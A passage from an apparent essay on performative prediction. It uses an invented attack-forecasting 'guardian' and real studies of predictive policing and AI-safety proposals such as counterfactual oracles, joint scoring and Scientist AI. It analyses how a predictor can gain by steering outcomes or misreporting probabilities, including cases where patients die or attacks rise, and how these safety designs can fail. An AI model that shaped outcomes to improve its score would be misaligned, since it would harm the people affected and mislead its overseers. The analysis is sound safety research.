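The performative optimum overstates the risk, forecasting 34 percent when 19 percent attack, but it scores better because rarer attacks are easier to predict. The forecast that prevents the most attacks scores worst of the three, so a system that searched for the performative optimum would not choose the safest policy.

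A self-fulfilling forecast creates a similar gap. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, which is 1 or −1, and on the forecast. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the strength of the feature's effect and ε the strength of the forecast's. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model, which has the lowest possible squared error, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1. The coin would land heads 70 percent of the time if forecasts had no effect on it. The stable model forecasts 75 percent, and the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83 percent, but the coin lands heads 77 percent of the time, so the optimal model is miscalibrated.

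The same paper proves that, for a strongly convex loss, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the case changes. For groups like A under graded raids, L is 1 and the bound is 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is useful when people barely respond to forecasts, but it is weak for a guardian, whose purpose is to change what happens.

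When force provokes attacks, the first forecast can determine where retraining ends up. The graded raids on Group B had three consistent forecasts: 0.10, 0.29 and 0.95. Retraining moves the forecast away from the middle one. A first forecast of 0.30 rises through 0.31, 0.34, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.77 to 0.95, while one of 0.28 falls to 0.10 within five retrainings. An informant who exaggerated a little at the outset could therefore raise the number of attacks from 10 to 95 per hundred groups.

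The later data would not expose the mistake. Engineers only have to retrain a model on current data and see whether another model does better to check that it is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never give engineers a reason to replace it. Checking that a model is optimal is much harder, because it requires knowing how every rival model would have done on the population that the rival would have produced.

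### Finding danger where the guardian looks

In these examples the guardian at least counts attacks correctly. But catastrophes are rare, so a real guardian would have to learn mostly from lesser events, such as plots, thefts of dangerous material and suspicious purchases. It would find those mainly where it searched, so its searches would shape its data even if they didn't change anyone's behaviour.

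The police have the same difficulty with crimes that nobody reports. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. The starting balls represent past crime records.

1. Each day, somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the city's only officer goes to the neighbourhood of that colour.
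2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the neighbourhood's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

When the two crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols is a random number whose distribution depends only on the starting balls, so no one can learn from the patrols that the neighbourhoods are alike. When the rates are 10 and 11 percent, all patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with the higher rate, because its share of the new balls always exceeds its share of the urn. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each neighbourhood, the one with the higher rate gains about 52 percent of the new balls. Once it has 60 percent of the urn, it gains about 62 percent.

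Ensign and colleagues then simulated drug policing in Oakland, California. They took the two areas with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379, and estimated daily drug use in each from public health data. They assumed that police should be assigned in proportion to crime, which would put 56.7 percent of the force in the first area. The urn model sent 100 percent there. It did the same when they paired the first area with one that had only 7 recorded incidents, although the first area's proportional share was then 61.0 percent.

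Adding crimes that residents report to the data helps, because those reports don't depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first area a share of about 60 percent instead of 56.7. This result is optimistic, because the model assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. A guardian could rely on others to report explosions, but not plots that only the plotters know about.

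The paper corrects for this by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If officers spend 90 percent of their days in one neighbourhood, the software ignores 90 percent of the crimes they find there and 10 percent of those they find in the other. In simulations, the corrected urn learned the true ratio. The commercial system PredPol also learned it, though with considerable noise, once its simulated data went through the same filter. The method needs some visits everywhere, since no reweighting can recover what happens in a place police never visit.

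### Chicago's list of people at risk

Ensign and colleagues simulated their patrols, but Chicago's police tried a forecast about individuals in practice, and Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. The model estimated who was likely to become a homicide victim by counting how many people arrested alongside a person had later become victims, and how many victims were one step further away in the network of joint arrests. On 26 March 2013, the department put 426 people on its Strategic Subjects List and left district commanders to decide what to do about them. Many commanders did little. More than two-thirds of the 48 presentations that commanders gave at the department's management meetings did not mention the list.

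The department refused to choose people at random, so the researchers looked for others with similar scores whom it had left off. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one such link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who most resembled the people on the list. The weighted comparison group was equivalent to 273 people. Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to be victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city had about 3.9 fewer homicides a month after the list appeared, but the researchers also found significant falls when they repeated the test with false starting dates, and concluded that the decline had begun earlier.

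The extra arrests could mean that people on the list shot more often, that police caught them more often, or that the list included people whom police already suspected. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list as a source of leads for closing shooting cases. CEBCP's *Individuals*, a summary by the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, likewise reports that the analysis pointed to closer surveillance rather than more shootings. But department staff had used their own intelligence to choose among high scorers, and even after weighting, people on the list had higher average scores than the comparison group (269 against 209). The researchers adjusted for the scores but could not adjust for what the staff knew.

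Court verdicts offer a partial check, because police do not decide them. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis, compared people eligible for the list with similar people who were not. Those eligible were 2.07 times more likely to be found not guilty of all charges, and people with earlier drug arrests drove this result. Police may have arrested eligible people on weaker evidence, but one thesis is not enough to establish this. A model trained on arrests would count those arrests as successes.

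Arrests could also feed back into the scores. If officers arrest someone on the list together with three friends, the arrest creates new links in the network, and if one of the four is later killed, the others' scores rise. Fybish and Susnjak call this a feature feedback loop, in which decisions based on a model change the model's inputs. Saunders and colleagues did not test whether this happened in Chicago.

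### When prevention makes a warning sign look harmless

Successful prevention can hide a danger, just as repeated patrols can exaggerate one. In an influenza example from Liley and colleagues, a risk assessment leads a country to vaccinate widely, and few people then fall ill. A new assessment based only on the recent data shows a low risk, which suggests that vaccination is unnecessary.

In their second example, a hospital score correctly identifies a drug as a danger. Doctors who see the score take patients off the drug, and fewer of those patients need emergency admission. Analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes. In those data, patients who started on the drug did fairly well, so the new score underestimates the drug's danger.

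In their notation, the first score estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for a patient with features X. The second estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], where do(ρ₀) means that somebody has calculated the first score, ρ₀, and given it to people who can act on it. The second score is accurate as long as doctors continue to use the first, so the analysts make a mistake when they replace the first with the second.

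In medicine, Matthew Lenert and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that prognostic models would become "victims of their own success", because the better the interventions they prompt, the worse the models appear to perform. Liley and colleagues extended this to models that are updated repeatedly. They also showed that a new model's measured performance can be worse than the last one's even if the new model would be more accurate without interventions, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

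The damage is easy to see when the guardian can't raid every group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 groups have bought explosives, another 100 have published threats, and the guardian can raid only 100 groups a year. Without raids, 40 of the groups that bought explosives and 15 of those that published threats would attack. Raiding all 100 groups of either kind would cut that kind's number of attackers to 5.

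| | Latest data suggest | Guardian raids | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Buyers 0.40, threateners 0.15 | Buyers | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Year 2 | Buyers 0.05, threateners 0.15 | Threateners | 40 + 5 = 45 |
| Year 3 | Buyers 0.40, threateners 0.05 | Buyers | 5 + 15 = 20 |

The guardian would do best to raid the buyers every year, which would hold attacks at 20. Instead it raids the wrong groups every second year. Explosives are as dangerous as before, but because the guardian's raids prevented attacks by buyers, the retrained model rates buying explosives as fairly safe.

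Fybish and Susnjak separate external shifts in the data, such as an ageing population, from internal shifts that a model causes. Retraining is a reasonable response to an external shift. Liley and colleagues observe that people who update a model carelessly treat every error as the result of an external shift, and that distinguishing external from internal shifts usually requires observing people more often, including after the intervention but before the outcome.

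One of their proposals, successive adjuvancy, keeps the old score and adds the new one to it. The guardian would keep raiding groups like A because of the original forecast of 0.40, and would read the new figure of 0.05 as the risk that remains after the raid. Since 0.05 is below the threshold, it would do nothing further, and attacks would stay at 5 in a hundred. Each forecast would keep a clear meaning. However, this part of their work has not been peer reviewed, and in some of their simulations the scores behaved chaotically. The cost of adding interventions can also grow without limit. For a guardian, the bigger problem is that the 0.40 forecast gets older every year, and only groups the guardian leaves alone could show whether it is still right.

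### Few cases and adversaries who remember

The original condition on ε compares the parameters of two models, but people respond to a model's forecasts, and two neural networks with very different parameters can make nearly the same forecasts. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the population depend on the model's predictions instead. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by how much the modeller knows about the distribution map. A modeller who can simulate people's responses can retrain many times on a computer before releasing anything. One who can't must learn the responses by using models on real people, and finding the optimum generally means exploring the whole map, so a guardian would have to try out policies that let attacks happen.

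Most of this theory also assumes that the world has no memory. According to the survey, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first, so the same model always produces the same population. Armed groups probably do remember past raids. The group in the recruitment example grew from 50 members to 74 during a year of identical monthly raids, so a forecast that was consistent in January could be wrong by December. Theorists have begun to study versions with memory, which they call stateful. In a stateful world, the guardian has to learn a reaction function that its own raids keep changing.

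Having few cases causes problems even if the reaction function does not change. With finite data, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence only if ε < γ/(2β), half the earlier limit, and the graded raids on Group A, with ε of 0.875, are well above it. The number of cases their proof requires grows like (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where δ is the error allowed and m is the number of quantities recorded about each case. With ε at 0.4, δ at 0.05 and five quantities, this comes to more than 300 million, before any constants. That is the worst case, and simple problems need far fewer. But even when estimating a single number, the attack rate among ten groups with a true risk of 0.26 typically varies by about 0.14 from chance alone, as much as the difference between 0.40 and 0.26. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 60 percent chance that fifty years will pass without one,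 and a model trained only on that record would forecast zero.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, reject the search for equilibrium. Drawing on years of work with governments, they argue that institutions should judge a model by comparing its effects with those of the practice it replaced. They think a comparison with having no model is hopeless, because once the model is in use, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Their standard is sensible when an agency first adopts a model, but after a guardian has run for ten years, the practice it replaced is out of date as a comparison.

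Adversaries are the hardest part. The theory does cover people who try to look better to a model, such as loan applicants who change their finances to improve their credit scores. In the standard version, the institution releases its model first, and each applicant then makes whatever changes are worthwhile. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can still converge if these responses are mild enough. Each applicant reacts only to the current model, and one applicant among thousands has no reason to try to influence the next one.

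A guardian may have so few adversaries that each one's behavior affects the record, and they may be patient enough to plan for the next model. If they noticed that the guardian raids groups like A only every other year, they could postpone their attacks to the years without raids. If all 35 attacks that a round of raids appears to prevent were postponed, the raids would prevent nothing, but the record for each raid year would still show only 5 attacks. Adversaries could also make warning signs unreliable. If explosives purchases trigger raids, a group could pay harmless people to buy explosives until the data showed that buyers rarely attack, and then buy its own.

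## Rewarding a predictor for accuracy when it can influence the outcome

Retraining moves a forecast towards what happened last year, without comparing the outcomes that different forecasts would have caused. Suppose instead that the guardian's builders reward its predictor for low squared error, and that the predictor can work out how the world will respond to each possible forecast.

For groups like B, both consistent forecasts are correct, but 0.95 has a lower expected error than 0.10 (0.0475 against 0.09), and no other report does better. The predictor therefore announces 0.95, which leads to the raid and the extra attacks.

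For groups like A, any report below the raid threshold of 0.30 has an expected error above 0.25. The best report is 0.30, because it is the closest to the risk after a raid, 0.05, of all the reports that trigger one. Its expected error is 0.11, even though it is six times the true risk.

Steering prevents attacks by groups like A only because of the particular probabilities involved. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. The report that scores best is exactly 70 percent, which is just too low to trigger the care. Its expected squared error is 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13, whereas any report that triggered the care would have an expected squared error of more than 0.41. As a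 result, 90 of every 100 such patients die, compared with 20 if they had received the care. As with Group A, the intervention would move the risk from above the threshold to below it, but here the predictor scores better if the intervention is withheld.

### Why the correct forecast rarely scores best

A predictor can gain by steering even if the guardian has no threshold. When the true probability is g(p), the expected squared error of a report p is p² − 2p·g(p) + g(p). Where g is smooth, the best report (unless it is 0 or 1) satisfies

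p − g(p) = g′(p) × (p − ½).

The left side is the difference between the forecast and the true probability. On the right, g′(p) is how many points the true probability moves for each point added to the forecast. The forecast is correct only if it has no influence at that point or is exactly ½.

The graded raids on Group A, where g′ is −0.875, show why. Raising the report from the consistent forecast of 0.26 to 0.27 makes it slightly wrong, which adds about 0.0004 to the expected error. But it also leads to a slightly harsher raid, which makes attacks less likely and lowers the expected error by about 0.0043. Raising the report further keeps reducing the expected error up to the performative optimum, 0.34.

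A predictor can gain a tiny improvement in accuracy by misreporting a probability by a wide margin. Suppose the true probability rises by half a point for each point added to the forecast, and the only forecast that matches the probability it produces is 0.51. The predictor minimizes its expected squared error by reporting 1.00, which raises the true probability to about 0.76 and cuts the error from 0.250 to 0.245. The event it reports as certain then fails to happen about one time in four.

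Other scoring rules have the same defect. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if an honest report is the single best one when reports cannot affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that for every such rule, some mild reaction function has a single consistent forecast that is not the best-scoring report. They also proved that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring report is almost never a consistent forecast, unless it lies at the edge of the scale.

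One example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Its consistent forecasts are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. Of these, 0.10 and 0.90 tie for the lowest expected squared error, at 0.09. Forecasting that a run is certain gives the lowest expected error of any forecast, 0.054, because publishing it makes a run about 95 percent likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear reaction functions. The best-scoring report missed the truth by 0.10 on average, on a scale where two forecasts can be at most 1.41 apart. These are toy models, and nobody has measured a real forecaster's reaction function well enough to say whether errors of that size are typical.

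### How steering could arise without anyone intending it

A predictor gains by steering the outcome only if something in its training or use compares the results of different forecasts. Ordinary retraining doesn't make that comparison, so a predictor that starts by forecasting 0.10 for groups like B keeps forecasting 0.10, even though 0.95 would score better.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the AI agent theorist Abram Demski, dramatizes this disagreement. A company builds a machine that predicts whatever its users ask about, and people argue over whether it will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. One argument is that training only corrects each prediction towards what happened, so it never searches for a prediction that would change events. The counterargument is that the parts of a large learned system might resemble traders in a prediction market, where anyone who can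 influence an event can bet on it and then bring it about.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike gave a more concrete reason for concern in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). A learning algorithm may not learn to improve its performance by changing its own future data, but adding a second layer of selection on top of it can produce models that do. One such layer is population-based training, in which engineers train many copies of a model at once and repeatedly replace the worst performers with variations on the best.

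Suppose ten copies of the guardian's predictor each cover 100 groups like B. Nine forecast 0.10, and the tenth forecasts 0.95 because an informant exaggerated. No copy compares alternative forecasts, but the tenth has an expected error of 0.0475, compared with 0.09 for the others, so engineers who keep the best performer will usually keep that one. If they replace the other nine with copies of it, attacks rise from 185 to 950 a year.

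Hudson lists several other ways in which a predictor could come to steer outcomes. It may contain a search procedure that picks the report with the best expected score. It may have learned only from historical records and then be used where its answers affect what happens. Economic competition can also favour predictors that steer, even if a company makes no mistakes in training its own. If governments renew the contracts of whichever supplier has the most accurate record, they favour suppliers whose forecasts make the world predictable. In the extreme case, this could favour forecasts that lead to people's deaths, since, as Hudson notes, a dead person is more predictable than a living one.

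### Changing the scoring rule

The formula for the best report has a general version. For any smooth proper scoring rule, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the event has probability p and the report has no influence. G always curves upwards. The best report then satisfies

p − g(p) = g′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p),

where G′ is the slope of G and G″ is its curvature. For squared error, the ratio G′/G″ is p − ½, which gives the earlier formula. Since the builders choose G, they can look for one that keeps the ratio small everywhere.

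For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found such a rule. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K at every p, so the report with the highest expected score differs from the true probability by g′(p)/K. To choose K, the builders need to know the most that the forecast can affect the true probability. For example, if changing the forecast by one percentage point never moves the true probability by more than 0.875 points, setting K to 87.5 keeps the error to at most one percentage point.

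This rule penalizes mistakes far more heavily in one part of the scale than in another. The penalty for a small error grows in proportion to e^(Kp), so with K at 87.5, the penalty for an error near 0.75 is about ten billion billion times the penalty for an equal error near 0.25. A predictor trained this way would have almost no reason to learn anything about the lower range. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable, because every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

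The rule also rewards some consistent forecasts more than others. Under the graded raids on Group B, whose consistent forecasts are 0.10, 0.29 and 0.95, an exponential rule that grows with p favours a report close to 0.95. Its mirror image, G(p) = e^(−Kp), favours one close to 0.10. A guardian's builders might like the mirrored rule because it rewards low risk, but it barely penalises errors about high risks, which are the ones the guardian exists to find. With a sharp raid threshold, neither rule offers any guarantee, because g jumps at the threshold and its slope there is unbounded.

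Oesterheld and colleagues showed that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the builders know only a limit on the forecast's influence. When the influence is weak, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that limit. A guardian that distinguishes between no attack, a small attack and a mass-casualty attack has three outcomes.

### Scoring predictors against each other

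Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the guardian could take. Once the action is fixed, the forecast can't change the outcome by changing the action. But the forecasts still influence which action the guardian takes, and a predictor can gain from that.

Suppose the guardian asks for the risk of attack with and without a raid, and chooses the action with the lower risk. The honest answers for Group B are 0.95 with a raid and 0.10 without. The guardian leaves the group alone, and the predictor's expected error is 0.09. If the predictor instead reports 0.96 without a raid, the guardian raids, the forecast of 0.95 proves correct, and the expected error falls to 0.0475. Nobody can test the false 0.96, because the guardian raids. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that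 treats outcomes and actions alike can guarantee that a single predictor scores best by answering honestly.

Hudson's remedy uses at least two predictors and scores each by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If steering makes the outcome easier to predict, it does so for every predictor, so the gains cancel. The guardian also needs a suitable rule for combining the forecasts. In the simplest version, it takes the action that received the single most favourable forecast from any predictor.

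The table applies this to Group B. Both predictors report 0.95 with a raid, and they may differ on the risk without one.

| Reported risk without a raid | Guardian's choice | Expected error, first predictor | Expected error, second predictor | First predictor's joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.10 | No raid | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| First says 0.96, second says 0.10 | No raid | 0.83 | 0.09 | −0.74 |
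| Both say 0.96 | Raid | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |

A predictor that exaggerates alone loses heavily, since the guardian follows the other one and tests the exaggeration. If both exaggerate, either could gain 0.74 by switching to 0.10, so the false answers are not an equilibrium. Hudson proved that honest answers are always an equilibrium under this scheme, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. Only this kind of zero-sum scoring achieves this. In a toy environment, models trained on the zero-sum objective did not learn to steer, even when the environment encouraged it. The objective also removed steering that a model had already learned, faster and more completely than removing the original incentive did.

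The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If both predictors mistakenly put the risk without a raid at 0.96, the guardian raids every time, both receive zero, and neither has a reason to investigate. Two copies of the same model, trained on the same record of raids, would probably share such a mistake.

Taking the most favourable forecast also lets one overoptimistic predictor decide. If one of them wrongly put the risk after a raid at 0.02, the guardian would raid Group B, and the predictor would get its bad score only after people had been harmed. Averaging the forecasts is more robust, but Hudson proves that it works only for two predictors, or for more if they can form coalitions. Another rule, which always takes an action the predictors disagree about, gives them a strict incentive to be honest about every action. But in practice even slight noise in the forecasts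 would create disagreement about every action, and the guardian would act more or less at random.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, a predictor that has no influence in the cases that determine its reward. In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong 2019) describes one version of the design.

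1. The oracle makes a prediction.
2. On some occasions a device erases the prediction before anybody sees it, and the oracle receives a signal that this has happened.
3. The oracle's task is always to give the best prediction for the case in which erasure occurs, so only the outcomes of erased cases can show whether it succeeded.
4. When there is no erasure, people read the prediction and use it as they like.

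For Group B, an erased forecast brings no raid, so the best answer is 0.10. Announcing 0.95 would gain the predictor nothing, because it is scored only when nobody hears the forecast. For Group A, the best answer is 0.40. Both answers are the baseline risk, which is the risk if nobody sees the prediction. Armstrong points out that this is easier to interpret than a self-confirming prediction. He adds that comparing the oracle's predictions with and without the assumption of erasure shows how much room there is for manipulation. A predictor that gave 0.10 and 0.95 for the same group would show that its forecast could add 85 percentage points to the risk.

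The design depends on the erased prediction having no influence on the world. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, point out that people who lose the answer to an important question will probably ask it again in other words. If the oracle answers the second time and they act on it, the prediction influences the world even though the first answer was erased. The same happens, less obviously, whenever the answer to one question can be inferred from the answer to another.

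Several oracles can also undo each other's protection against self-fulfilling predictions. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own answer but people will see the other's. If publishing one oracle's answer would make it false, the other predicts the resulting price instead, so the only stable answers are self-fulfilling.

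Two guardians watching Group B would have this problem. If the second guardian forecasts 0.95 and raids, the group attacks with probability 0.95 even when the first guardian's forecast has been erased. The first guardian's best forecast is then also 0.95, and the same is true with the two guardians swapped. Both could also settle on 0.10, but the erasures don't favour this better result. The builders could erase both forecasts together, but this requires rival organisations or governments to coordinate.

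A single oracle could run into the same difficulty over time if it expects that people who lose its answer will build and consult another oracle. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the oracle would have to predict a world in which no oracles can exist, and they know of no way to train it to do so. Such a world might also differ too much from the real one for the oracle's predictions to be useful.

### Removing consequences from the training signal

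Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to remove the reward for influence from every part of training. Their proposal, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Training aims to make these estimates match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. The data separate established facts, such as measurements, from *communication acts*, such as a particular person making a particular claim. This separation is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions that appear in human writing.

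*The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, where Bengio and several colleagues work, illustrates the danger with a Brazil footballer who has to predict a World Cup result. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Under the proposed safeguard, *consequence-invariance*, nothing in the training objective, the rule for updating the Predictor or the rule for choosing among saved versions may reward or select a Predictor because of what its released answers cause or are expected to cause.

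Under this requirement, the engineers with ten copies could not keep the copy whose forecasts had the best record in actual use. They could compare the copies only on the fixed data, where the forecast of 0.95 would gain no advantage from the raids it caused. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers when somebody asks about them. The requirement only forbids choosing a Predictor because of those consequences.

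Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version. They consider relabellings of future events, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss, that leave the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart identically. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast influences the direction. An invariant Predictor cannot pull the number towards +10 from both sides without pulling it equally towards −10, so it cannot steer the number to either.

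This symmetry does not protect against pulling the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. More generally, the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable relabellings exist. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. A terrorist attack and a quiet year are not mirror images in the way heads and tails are, so the formal property might have little bearing on the events a guardian cares about. The simpler ban on rewards based on consequences would still apply to those events.

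The ban applies within each training run, so observations of a released forecast's effects may enter the next run's data as ordinary records. If ninety-five raided groups attack, the next Predictor has to work out from those records whether the groups were dangerous or the raids provoked them. Consequence-invariance removes a motive for getting this wrong, but the records still lack a comparison with groups that nobody raided.

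### Comparing an answer with silence

An accurate answer can still do harm, so Scientist AI places a *guardrail* between the Predictor and its users. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harm the designers have specified, both if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of the harm (the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by a set amount or more, the software returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the procedure would work and a 30 percent chance that the answer will lead to harm, and the system withholds the answer.

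The guardrail would work well for Group B. Releasing the forecast of 0.95 leads to a raid and a 95 percent risk of attack, compared with 10 percent if the system withholds it. The release raises the odds of an attack from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, so almost any sensible limit would block it.

Group A is harder because releasing no forecast for these groups is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that an answer should, if possible, be one the Predictor would still endorse after its release, which is the condition for a consistent forecast. When no such answer exists, they suggest releasing one that misses by as little as possible. For groups like A, a report just below 0.30 misses by 10 points, while the honest baseline of 0.40 brings a raid and misses by 35. A system that followed this suggestion would report just under 0.30, the guardian would stay away, and 40 groups in every hundred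 would attack instead of 5. The guardrail would not block this report, since releasing no forecast would also have led to 40 attacks.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that might give dangerous advice, but less so for a guardian, which exists because its designers think doing nothing is dangerous.

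### What the safety bound assumes

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the probability that training will produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm, compared with permanent silence, by more than the designers allow. They judge this by the ideal posterior, not by what would really happen. The bound is

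probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

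The theorem follows easily from these definitions, so the argument depends on C and R being small. The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If each error had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent. The case for a small C relies on consequence-invariance, under which training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors and could favour them only by accident.

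This reasoning is weaker when applied to a guardian, for two reasons. First, the argument for a small R is explicitly about harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. One wrong answer about Group B could cause serious harm if the guardrail underestimated how the group would react to a raid and released the forecast of 0.95. The theorem would still be true, but R might not be small. Second, Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect. Adversaries who pay harmless people to buy explosives violate that assumption. The Predictor would correctly record who bought what, but it could still draw the wrong conclusion.

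Nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The ideal posterior must also be safe behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers, because many small permitted increases in risk could add up to a large one. The bound doesn't cover honest errors caused by too little data, and a guardian against unprecedented catastrophes would always have too little. The paper states requirements for a system but reports no tests of one, so its case remains theoretical.

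### Self-fulfilling answers that nobody rewards

A capable model might give self-fulfilling answers even if nothing in training rewarded them. Rubi and Johannes observe that historical records contain no cases in which the model's own answer changed the outcome. A model that predicts the world as it would be without its answer could therefore fit the records as well as one that allows for its answer's effects. Engineers would learn which one they had built only when it was used.

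They also describe a model that doesn't account for the influence of its own answer, but has learned that people consult a certain AI system and act on what it tells them. To predict events, the model has to predict that system's answer. Since the model is that system, its prediction depends on itself and can settle on a self-fulfilling answer. Rubi and Johannes think this may be safer than a deliberate choice because the answer wasn't selected for its effects, but nobody knows in advance which answer it will be.

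Bengio and colleagues reply that forecasting the effects of an answer is different from choosing the answer for its effects. Their Predictor must treat a released answer as an outside intervention. "What is the risk of attack if the system releases 0.95?" and "What is the risk if it releases nothing?" are then separate questions, each with a single correct probability. The surrounding software, rather than the Predictor, does any search for a self-consistent answer. It must follow explicit rules that people can audit, including any rule for choosing among several consistent forecasts. They also argue that pursuing a hidden goal that emerged by accident would require a coordinated pattern of false estimates, which is rare to begin with and which training penalises. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions that could help it carry out a plan.

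The argument about false estimates works better against a model that deceives its users than against self-fulfilling answers, which can be accurate. Suppose somebody asks the Predictor for the probability that a group like B will attack, without saying what the system will release or what the guardian will do. The honest answer depends on what the Predictor expects to happen. If the guardian has usually forecast 0.95 for such groups and raided them, the correct probability is close to 0.95. The training loss would not penalise that answer, since it matches the posterior. If the guardian then treated 0.95 as the risk of leaving the group alone, it would raid the group, which would probably then attack.

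Asking separately about releasing and withholding the forecast would avoid the mistake, provided the Predictor has learned the difference between observing that a forecast was released and causing its release. Bengio and colleagues require this and suggest teaching it through small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes. It is an open question whether a model that learned the distinction in such cases would apply it correctly to armed groups.

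### A guardian is more than a predictor

Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to the Predictor. It does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, several Predictors that interact, or systems that use a Predictor to act. They accept that a system built around a non-agentic Predictor may itself be an agent, and they want its goals written in code that people can inspect.

A guardian needs a planner to propose and plan raids. If its builders trained the planner by rewarding it for preventing attacks, they would be rewarding it for consequences, which consequence-invariance forbids for the Predictor. The planner could then gain by influencing the Predictor's evidence. For example, it might send informants only to groups it was already inclined to raid, which would produce more evidence against those groups and leave little about others. An honest Predictor would report the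 probabilities that this evidence supported.

The Predictor could still act as a guardrail on the planner by estimating the harm from each proposed raid and comparing it with the harm from a default action. Bengio and colleagues note that a system that acts needs a conservative default. Neither obvious default is conservative for a guardian, because leaving every group alone leads to 40 attacks per hundred groups like A, and raiding every group leads to 95 attacks per hundred groups like B.

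## Which question the guardian should ask its predictor

Even an honest predictor will mislead a guardian that asks it a vague question. "How likely is this group to attack?" can have several correct answers, because the probability depends on whether the guardian raids the group and on what the group has heard. The guardian could make the question precise in four ways. The table gives the answers for the invented groups, assuming the guardian raids any group with a forecast of 0.30 or more.

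| What the guardian asks for | Groups like A | Groups like B |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline risk | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| The risk under each action | 0.40 without a raid, 0.05 with one | 0.10 without a raid, 0.95 with one |
| A forecast that is still correct after the response to it | None exists | 0.10 or 0.95 |
| A set of values that allows for the response | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.10 alone, or 0.10 to 0.95 |

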